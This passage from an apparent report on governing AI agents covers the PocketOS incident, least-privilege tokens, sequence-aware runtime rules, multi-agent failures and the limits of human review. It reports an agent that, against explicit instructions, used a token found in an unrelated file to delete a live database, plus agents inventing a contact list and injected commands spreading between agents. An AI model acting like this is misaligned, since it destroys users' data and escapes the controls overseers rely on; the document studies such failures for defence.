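The results also suggest that the retailer should move its most important rules from the policy document into the instructions, and replace any line telling the agent never to leave a case unfinished with one that says when to stop. Moving every rule would make the instructions very long. For payments above $150, the payment software can itself check for the clerk's approval and reject any request without it.

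## How does one wrong action become a serious failure?

A check inside the payment software works even when an agent ignores its instructions. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had no such check on its live database, and a programming agent deleted it in about nine seconds. The agent chose badly, but the damage also depended on what its access token allowed, how quickly the hosting company carried out deletions and what happened to the backups.

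### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS used Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS tested changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use. Programmers call the live system production.

On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume.

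The agent needed an access token to do this. According to an early trade report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it searched the company's code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for managing web domains, but the agent used it to send a one-line command to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

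PocketOS lost three months of bookings and new customer registrations. It restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, which looked likely to take weeks. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

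### The agent's choice and its surroundings

The agent could have stopped and reported the mismatch. Instead it took a token that nobody had given it for this task and deleted a volume without checking whether production depended on it. Its instructions also explicitly prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models compose such explanations after the event, so this is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

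The same bad guess might have done PocketOS very little harm under other conditions. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway blog post, describes the conditions that made it serious. The token worked on everything in the account, whether live or not. The API deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. The command also triggered a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything that belongs to it, so the backups seemed to be gone too.

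Crane and Railway agree on most of these facts but describe the token differently. Crane complained that nothing confined it to one environment, and according to the trade report, every token of this type had blanket permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required.

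The conflict may be smaller than it seems. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, while the trade report also criticises Railway for not limiting what a token could do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database.

They also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion had wiped them. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Both accounts fit what PocketOS could see. More than 30 hours after the deletion, according to the trade report, Railway still couldn't confirm whether recovery was possible. Even if disaster backups exist, a customer that hasn't been told about them may still have to rebuild its records by hand.

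Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully privileged token and an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Crane blamed the missing confirmation step, and wanted one that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving a text message. Typing the name wouldn't be enough, because an agent can do that too. Approval by text message or email would work only if the agent had no access to the phone or the mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

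Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It plans to make clearer what each token can access. It also encourages customers to connect agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's computer, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. The service has a fixed set of tools, but these restrict only the agents that use it, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that they prevent an agent from going rogue. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to bypass the routes Railway had designed.

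### Which single change would have prevented the loss?

Several changes could each have saved the data, but they rely on different things going right.

| Change | Would it have saved the data? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks | Yes | The model obeying an instruction that it in fact broke |
| The token works only in staging | Yes, if production has its own volume | Nobody leaving a broader token where the agent can find it |
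| A person approves the deletion through a separate channel | Probably | The person realising that the volume is live |
| The API waits 48 hours before deleting | Yes | Someone noticing within 48 hours |
| PocketOS keeps a daily backup with another company | All but the last day's changes | The backup being complete and easy to restore |

The 48-hour delay looks like the best single change for this incident. It would have worked regardless of the agent's reason or which token it used, and PocketOS noticed the problem well within that time. The customers might still have had a short interruption.

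A delay on deletions doesn't protect against other kinds of damage, though. With the same token, the agent might have changed live settings or exposed customer data, and nobody can take back data once it has left the company. A narrower token would have given less protection than a delay against this particular deletion, but more against everything else.

The answer also depends on which company is asking. Only Railway could add the delay, but PocketOS could have replaced the token, moved it out of the agent's reach or kept its own backup elsewhere. Any company that uses an agent can do the same without waiting for its supplier.

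### Limits that do not depend on the model

IMDA advises organisations to prefer fixed technical limits over instructions in a prompt. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should make the tool unavailable to it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

Least privilege is the basic limit. The retailer's refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to delete orders or change the refund policy. The retailer must also consider what other credentials the agent can find. If an administrator has left a token in a shared folder that the agent can read, the agent in effect has the administrator's permissions. An audit of only the agent's own token would miss this.

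Agents also need separate identities. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, issuing all identities from one central system, and linking each to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Suppose three of the retailer's agents share one login. The log shows that a refund was paid under that login but not which agent paid it, and the retailer can't block the faulty agent without blocking the other two. The log should also record whether an agent was acting on its own behalf or for a particular employee. As a rule, employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

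Current identity systems make this difficult in complicated cases. They usually assume one user with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it.

IMDA also recommends that an agent's permissions last only for a set time or a single session, and that the agent be unable to pass them on. PocketOS's token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. A token that expired after 15 minutes would probably have been useless by then. But an agent that already holds a valid token can do a lot of damage in 15 minutes, so short expiry times mainly prevent the misuse of forgotten or stolen tokens.

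A separate test environment needs its own storage and credentials. If an agent in the test environment can access a production token, that environment is not really separate from the live system. An organisation can also restrict a test environment's outbound network connections, so that a command to the live system fails even with a valid token.

Making actions reversible helps when the other limits fail. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes so that the user can review them together before any take effect. The refund agent could hold payments for an hour before the money leaves. If the retailer found that the agent had been reading last year's policy, it could cancel the payments still being held. It might cancel some correct ones too, but it could send those again.

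IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for actions that cannot be reversed, including permanent deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it.

The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent works out what is wrong and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

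Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is true of the reset itself. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can't undo what the impostor reads before someone notices. An organisation should therefore judge reversibility by an action's consequences as well as by whether the software can undo it. Approval helps only if the reviewer examines the request carefully.

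Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from errors that repeat. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $200 every two seconds. A $200 ceiling on each payment would let every payment through, and the retailer would lose $180,000 in half an hour. If the retailer normally refunds about $3,000 an hour, it could set a total limit of $10,000 an hour. This would stop the agent after 50 payments, in less than two minutes. But the payments would start again in the next hour, so reaching the limit should also alert someone who can switch the agent off.

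### When two permitted steps break a rule

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, so they can't prevent harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential records and to send email, but it shouldn't email those records to an outsider.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of an agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has completed so far. They write each rule as a function:

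π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path, *s\** is its proposed next step, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The path records the type, input and output of each completed step. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. As in Doshi and colleagues' design for the calendar agent, separate software applies the rule before each step and can allow the step, block it or refer it to a person.

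The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the scheme, because they make some paths less likely but cannot stop a step.

For example, a bank might advise companies on takeovers and also trade shares. It keeps an information barrier between the two departments so that traders don't learn about deals before the public does. An assistant agent has permission to read deal files and to write to the trading desk. When the agent opens a deal file, the shared record shows that the agent holds information from the advisory side. From then on, the barrier rule returns 1 for any message from the agent to the trading desk.

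| What the agent does | Ordinary permissions | Barrier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a deal file | Allow | Returns 0, allow |
| Writes to the trading desk without having read a deal file | Allow | Returns 0, allow |
| Reads a deal file, then writes to the trading desk | Allow both steps | Returns 1 at the second step, block |
| Writes to the trading desk, then reads a deal file | Allow both steps | Returns 0 at both steps, allow |

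The order matters because a message can't contain what the agent reads later. The rule is also cautious enough that it would block a harmless summary of the day's news, because it depends on what the agent has read and not on what the message contains. The bank could have someone approve such messages instead of blocking them all.

The shared record is needed once there is a second agent. Suppose the assistant reads the deal file and then asks another agent to write to the trading desk. The second agent has never opened the file, so its own path shows no violation. The rule works only if the restriction is passed along with the request. According to Kaptein and colleagues, how much information should pass between agents is an unsolved problem.

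A similar rule would stop the refund agent from getting around its $200 ceiling by splitting a $300 refund into two payments. The rule would apply the ceiling to the total paid on the order, so the second payment would bring the total to $300 and require a clerk's approval. The running total has to be in the shared record because a different copy of the agent may handle the customer's second message.

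Most such rules give a plain yes or no, but some give a value in between. One of Kaptein and colleagues' examples concerns data leaving the organisation. If the most sensitive record an agent has read scores 3 on a scale of 5, the rule returns 3/5, or 0.6, when the agent tries to send an external email. When several rules apply, the software combines them with the formula

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

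If another rule returns 0.2 for the same email, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. This is the probability that the email breaks at least one rule, provided the rules are independent. If both rules respond to the same confidential record, the formula counts one concern twice. Ten rules that each return 0.05 give a combined value of 0.40, so the software might block an email even though every rule returned a low value.

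Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of rules can interact in this way, and that nobody yet has enough data to show that a value of 0.7 corresponds to a real violation 70% of the time. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its example system comes from Kyvvu, a company they are affiliated with. But the case for checking sequences doesn't depend on the probabilities, because yes-or-no rules about approvals, totals and barriers are useful without them.

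Path rules might not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's live database. The agent sent its command straight to Railway, so a checker that monitored only the agent's approved tools would have missed it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run code may be able to bypass the checking software. An organisation has to block routes around the checker or put the check in the service that carries out the action. In any case, deleting the database was wrong whatever the agent had done before, so an ordinary ban on deletion would have been enough.

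### When several agents are involved

An agent that lacks permission for an action may get the same result by asking an agent that has it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Suppose the retailer adds a chat agent that cannot pay refunds. The chat agent tells the refund agent that a customer is entitled to $180, and the refund agent pays because it treats the message as an authorised instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the original authority at each important action and giving each agent only the permissions needed for the work delegated to it.

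Agents also become harder to stop when a supervising agent has started several others, because switching it off may leave them running. The shutdown signal should reach all of them, and each should have a time limit in case it doesn't.

False information can spread between agents even when nobody sends a message. In 2025, one agent in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

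A second agent that checks the first gives less protection than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose the refund agent and its checker are each wrong on 10% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of requests. If the checker instead repeats 60% of the refund agent's errors, it misses wrong decisions on 6% of requests. With 1,000 requests a day, that is 60 wrong decisions instead of at most 10.

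These problems can arise inside one organisation, which can at least inspect and stop all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this setting from organisations that share a set of rules, as in an online marketplace, and from the open internet, where no one is in charge. In both of those, each organisation controls only its own agents.

In their example of an unsanctioned purchase, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server equipment in a marketplace. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days, and in that time the company realises it meant to set the limit at $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal with the seller's agent above the new limit.

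If both agents belonged to the same company, someone could cancel the order. Here the seller may already have set the equipment aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented the problem by checking the limit again just before its agent committed to the deal. The marketplace could also provide a cooling-off period. Whether the buyer must honour the purchase is a legal question.

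Agents from different organisations may also use the same word differently. Suppose the retailer's agent books a courier with "delivery by Friday". The retailer means delivery to the customer's door, but in the courier's system the word refers to delivery to the local depot. A standard form with a field called "delivery" doesn't help, because both agents fill it in correctly by their own definitions. The organisations have to agree on the meaning beforehand.

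Malicious instructions can spread in a similar way. An attacker hides a command in text that an agent reads, and the agent passes the command on in its own messages. Each organisation may notice only one odd request. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that recorded 506 attempts to plant such commands within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They recommend filtering what agents read and using an agent that cannot take actions to rewrite untrusted text before other agents use it.

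Other failures happen without an attacker or a faulty agent. Imagine that thousands of households use agents to find the cheapest electricity. One supplier cuts its price slightly and all the agents switch to it. The supplier can't meet the demand and raises its price, so they all switch again. Every agent does what its owner wants, but together they make the market unstable. No single household could prevent this, but the marketplace could slow or pause transactions when too many customers switch at once.

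Sellers' agents can also learn that undercutting one another lowers their profits. In German petrol markets with only two or three competing stations, margins rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit means of communicating. A company profits when its agent and its rivals' agents stop undercutting one another, so it has little reason to look for this behaviour. The marketplace or a regulator therefore has to watch prices across all sellers.

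Evidence for these wider failures comes mostly from simulations, older algorithms and a few public experiments. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents with one another. But agents can also end up interacting without the company planning it. For example, a refund agent designed for human customers may already be dealing with a customer's agent, which can send hundreds of requests and keep arguing indefinitely.

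### What the limits cost

Every limit prevents some useful work as well as harmful work. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents in its suppliers' software to each supplier's own platform, so an agent can't finish a job that needs data from another supplier's system. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the trial stage because risk assessors can't list everything a flexible agent might do. Companies often respond by narrowing what the agent can do until the assessment covers it, which leaves mostly routine tasks.

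Approvals take time from people who already have other work. If a new rule sends the retailer's clerk 50 payments a day on top of the usual 100 cases, the time available falls from about four minutes per case to 2.8. The retailer can hire someone, accept longer waits or raise the threshold for approval. A spending limit can also delay honest customers on unusual days. After a batch of faulty kettles, some might use up the hourly allowance, and the rest would have to wait.

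If the checking software itself stops working, the organisation must either halt its agents or let them continue unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend halting them wherever the law requires the checks. The retailer could reasonably decide this separately for each type of action, holding all payments but letting the agent keep answering questions about orders.

A limit can also push an agent towards a route that nobody foresaw. The PocketOS agent got around an obstacle in staging by using a token from an unrelated file. Blocking only that token might have led the agent to look for another. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, too, agents often turned to an emergency option after the normal one failed.

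Removing alternative routes helps, as does giving the agent an acceptable one. For example, when the payment software rejects a refund, its error message could include an instruction for the agent to pass the case to a named queue and then close the task.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a kind of shadow mode that records what they would have blocked. This shows how much legitimate work a rule would stop, but not what the agent does after a refusal, because nothing is refused. To test that, the retailer needs to switch the rule on in a copy of its systems, leave a few fake tokens where the agent might look, and record whether the agent tries to use them.

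## When does human review catch an AI system's errors?

Several of the limits on the refund agent depend on a clerk. The payment software holds any refund above $150 until a clerk approves it, which protects the retailer only if the clerk rejects refunds that shouldn't be paid. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people reject requests they shouldn't approve. 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, and partway through each session a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

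One likely reason reviewers miss an AI system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. It can make people follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

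To catch an AI system's errors, a reviewer needs time, knowledge of the work, information beyond the model's own account, authority to refuse, and a reason to look. An organisation can influence all of these. Calling a system "human-approved", one of the four levels of human oversight that Jorgensen and colleagues describe, doesn't show whether its reviewers have them.

### Time and knowledge

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

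*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people who took longer to check figures accepted fewer wrong ones but also rejected more correct ones, after adjustment for other differences. The 2,784 participants were checking greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

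Participants' knowledge mattered more. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot, even though every screen showed a summary of those rules. Similarly, a refund clerk would likely notice an $800 refund for an $80 kettle, but might miss that refurbished goods have a different refund period.

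Experts also follow wrong advice, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

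Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead the people reviewing it. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with a plausible range of 8 to 20 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

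Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier experiment with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been on their own.

### Information beyond the model's own account

Suppose the refund agent reads last year's policy and proposes to refuse a refund for the leaking kettle. In its note to the clerk, it writes that the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago and that the limit is 30 days. The reasoning is sound, so a clerk who reads only the note will probably agree. To find the error, the clerk needs to see the current policy, preferably on the same screen. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

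A longer explanation from the model may not help reviewers catch its errors. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. It recommends keeping approval requests short, stating the risk in them, and training reviewers to recognise common faults, such as an agent using an outdated policy.

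A second opinion from other AI models seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating of its advice on each case, based on the average of ratings from three models of other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings will also miss errors that all the models share.

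The reviewer could also make a preliminary decision before seeing the model's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. This takes longer, so the retailer might reserve it for expensive refunds.

Asking reviewers whether the AI helps them is a poor substitute for checking their decisions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating showed that the AI had changed a student's mind but not whether their accuracy had improved.

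### Authority and a reason to look

A clerk with full authority to refuse a payment may still avoid refusing because it takes more work. In one version of Beck and colleagues' experiment, anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the right one. These participants let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The retailer should therefore avoid a form that takes one click to approve a payment but requires a paragraph to refuse it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can ask for a written justification for both approvals and refusals. It also recommends that the system refuse by default when no reviewer is available.

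Authority to override an AI system can also make decisions worse. Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Small rewards do little to make people check more carefully. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants the chance of a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and the offer had no meaningful effect. Attitudes made more difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. But if a retailer chose only sceptics as reviewers, they would also refuse more correct payments.

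Having a real stake in the work may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or interest in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all gave experts tasks from their own field. The radiologists and doctors in the experiments above were experts too, but no real patient depended on their answers.

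Managers can give staff a reason to check an AI system's output. Coaching and comparisons with colleagues may partly explain why Penda Health's clinical officers left fewer red warnings unresolved over time.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having an official sign off every result. The second kind relies on officials to recognise when the algorithm is wrong, which they do badly. The third kind sets no standard for what counts as meaningful.

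Green also claims that such policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. When critics say an agency's algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. This weakens the criticism, even though the algorithm is no better and the person catches few of its errors. The policy also shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

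One of Green's main examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment that allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Judges had to use their own discretion, and the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence. To improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences, and then the quality of the program matters.

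Green's proposed alternative would still allow human review, but an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The evidence for the first claim is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. The 2025 survey found little or no automation bias when experts did realistic work. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The type of decision also matters. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a refund clerk can check whether the customer has already received the money. The trial with colour-coded ratings suggests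 that better information can improve review, a possibility that Green leaves open.

These objections weaken the second claim less, since it holds wherever an organisation assumes, without checking, that review works. Green's description fits a retailer that tells its auditors "a clerk approves every large refund" but has never measured how many bad refunds the clerk stops.

### Do fewer approvals mean less supervision?

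Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 98% of the refund agent's decisions are right, a clerk who makes no mistakes will approve 98% of them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, but a low override rate can mean either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer.

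The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Reviewing a plan takes a single decision about something the user cares about, while permission requests can arrive dozens of times a day in the middle of other work. Plans may also need changing more often, so attention may not explain all of the difference.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active users of the command-line version have written standing permissions for such commands, and most of those permissions are broad enough to allow almost anything.

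Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent. Results among the company's own staff fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

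An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data cannot show whether anyone was watching the uninterrupted sessions.

Some users have probably moved to monitoring and others have stopped checking. Monitoring suits programming because tests reveal many mistakes and programmers can usually undo a change before release. It works less well when harm is fast or permanent. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in nine seconds, too quickly for someone watching the screen to understand the command and stop it.

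In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most approvals, the default on several of its plans. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to support a change in its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same test, and a check that blocks too much will annoy users into turning it off. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, though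 users who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### Losing the skill to review

People who rely on AI may gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI that highlights possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from before the clinics introduced it and some from after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

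This is a large drop for experienced doctors within a few months, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. The study measured how well doctors found growths without AI, which isn't quite the same as noticing when the AI has missed one. It also concerned image recognition, and the effect may be larger or smaller for people who review a language model's decisions.

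At Penda, by contrast, clinical officers seemed to learn from the tool's warnings. Timing may explain the difference. Penda's tool commented on what an officer had already written, so the officer still had to think first. The colonoscopy tool helps during the search, and a doctor may come to wait for its signal.

IMDA advises organisations to train staff so that they keep their basic skills. The retailer could also have each clerk decide ten refund requests a week without seeing the agent's proposal. This keeps the clerk in practice, and the retailer can investigate any request on which the clerk and the agent disagree.

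### Fifty hours of review a day

Even a skilled and attentive clerk can review only a limited number of cases. Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 a day. If each review takes three minutes, checking every case takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than seven clerks. If the clerks spot 70% of the errors, they catch 14 and miss six.

A random 10% sample takes five hours to review. On average, it contains two of the 20 errors, and the clerk catches 1.4 of them. The sample helps the retailer estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it prevents very few errors.

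The retailer can catch more errors by reviewing cases that are more likely to be wrong. A language model's stated confidence is often inaccurate, so the selection rule should use facts the retailer can check, such as an unreadable photograph, two possible orders or several recent claims from one customer. Suppose the rule selects 100 cases a day containing 12 of the 20 errors. The clerk still works five hours but now catches 8.4 errors, six times as many as with the random sample.

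However, the rule may select the wrong cases. If last year's policy is still in the shared folder, the agent will wrongly refuse customers who have clear photographs and only one order, and the rule will not select their cases. If these cases account for 19 of the 20 errors, the 100 selected cases contain only one error. The clerk then catches 0.7 errors a day, half as many as with a random sample. The retailer may also wrongly conclude that the agent makes few errors, because the clerk finds almost none in the supposedly riskiest cases.

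The retailer can guard against this by using part of the five hours to review cases the rule didn't select. The mixed plan covers 80 of the selected cases and a random 20 of the other 900. The table assumes that the clerk spots 70% of errors throughout.

| Review plan | Hours a day | Errors among reviewed cases | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | 20 | 14 |
| Random 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
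| 100 selected cases, good rule | 5 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 100 selected cases, bad rule | 5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mixed plan, good rule | 5 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Mixed plan, bad rule | 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If the rule is good, the retailer catches 1.6 fewer errors a day with the mixed plan. If the rule is bad, the retailer catches only slightly more than before, but the plan also reveals the problem. Over 20 working days, the clerk checks 400 unselected cases and finds about six errors, nearly all of them refusals that cite a 30-day limit. That pattern should be enough to prompt someone to look in the shared folder.

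The table doesn't count correct decisions that the clerk wrongly overturns. If the clerk overturns 2% of the agent's correct decisions, reviewing all 1,000 cases corrects 14 errors and creates almost 20 new ones, whereas reviewing 100 well-chosen cases corrects 8.4 and creates fewer than two. More review can therefore make the results worse when the agent is right most of the time.

The table also counts every error equally, though an unread report of an electric shock matters far more than a refund that is $10 short. The retailer should send all reports of electric shocks to a person, even those the rule does not select.

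This result depends on the 70% catch rate, which is an assumption. The retailer can measure the actual rate by planting cases with known errors in the clerk's queue, as in Anthropic's test, and ensuring that none leads to a payment. Planting two a day would give 100 cases in ten weeks. If the clerk caught 70 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 60% and 78%. If the clerk caught only 14, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the review would stop fewer than two of the 20 daily errors even with a good rule. In that case, the retailer would do better to lower the agent's payment limit until it found out whether the clerk lacked time, knowledge, information or a reason to look.

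## How can an organisation tell that a live system has gone wrong?

A clerk can estimate the refund agent's error rate by reviewing a sample of its decisions, but that rate can change without warning. After Christmas, many requests come from people who received a gift and have no order number. Someone may edit the policy folder, or the supplier may switch to another model. Specialists use "drift" to mean a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. To notice drift, an organisation needs post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system's behaviour and effects while people are using it.

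### Six kinds of monitoring

In a study for the US standards institute NIST, Rao and colleagues examined how organisations monitor AI and what makes monitoring difficult. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and one with 157 participants. By their count, about 200 participants came from outside government. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the collected statements into six kinds of monitoring, which the table applies to the refund agent.

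| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of decisions that follow the refund policy |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Slow answers from the payment service |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | How often clerks overrule the agent |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Customer messages that contain hidden commands |
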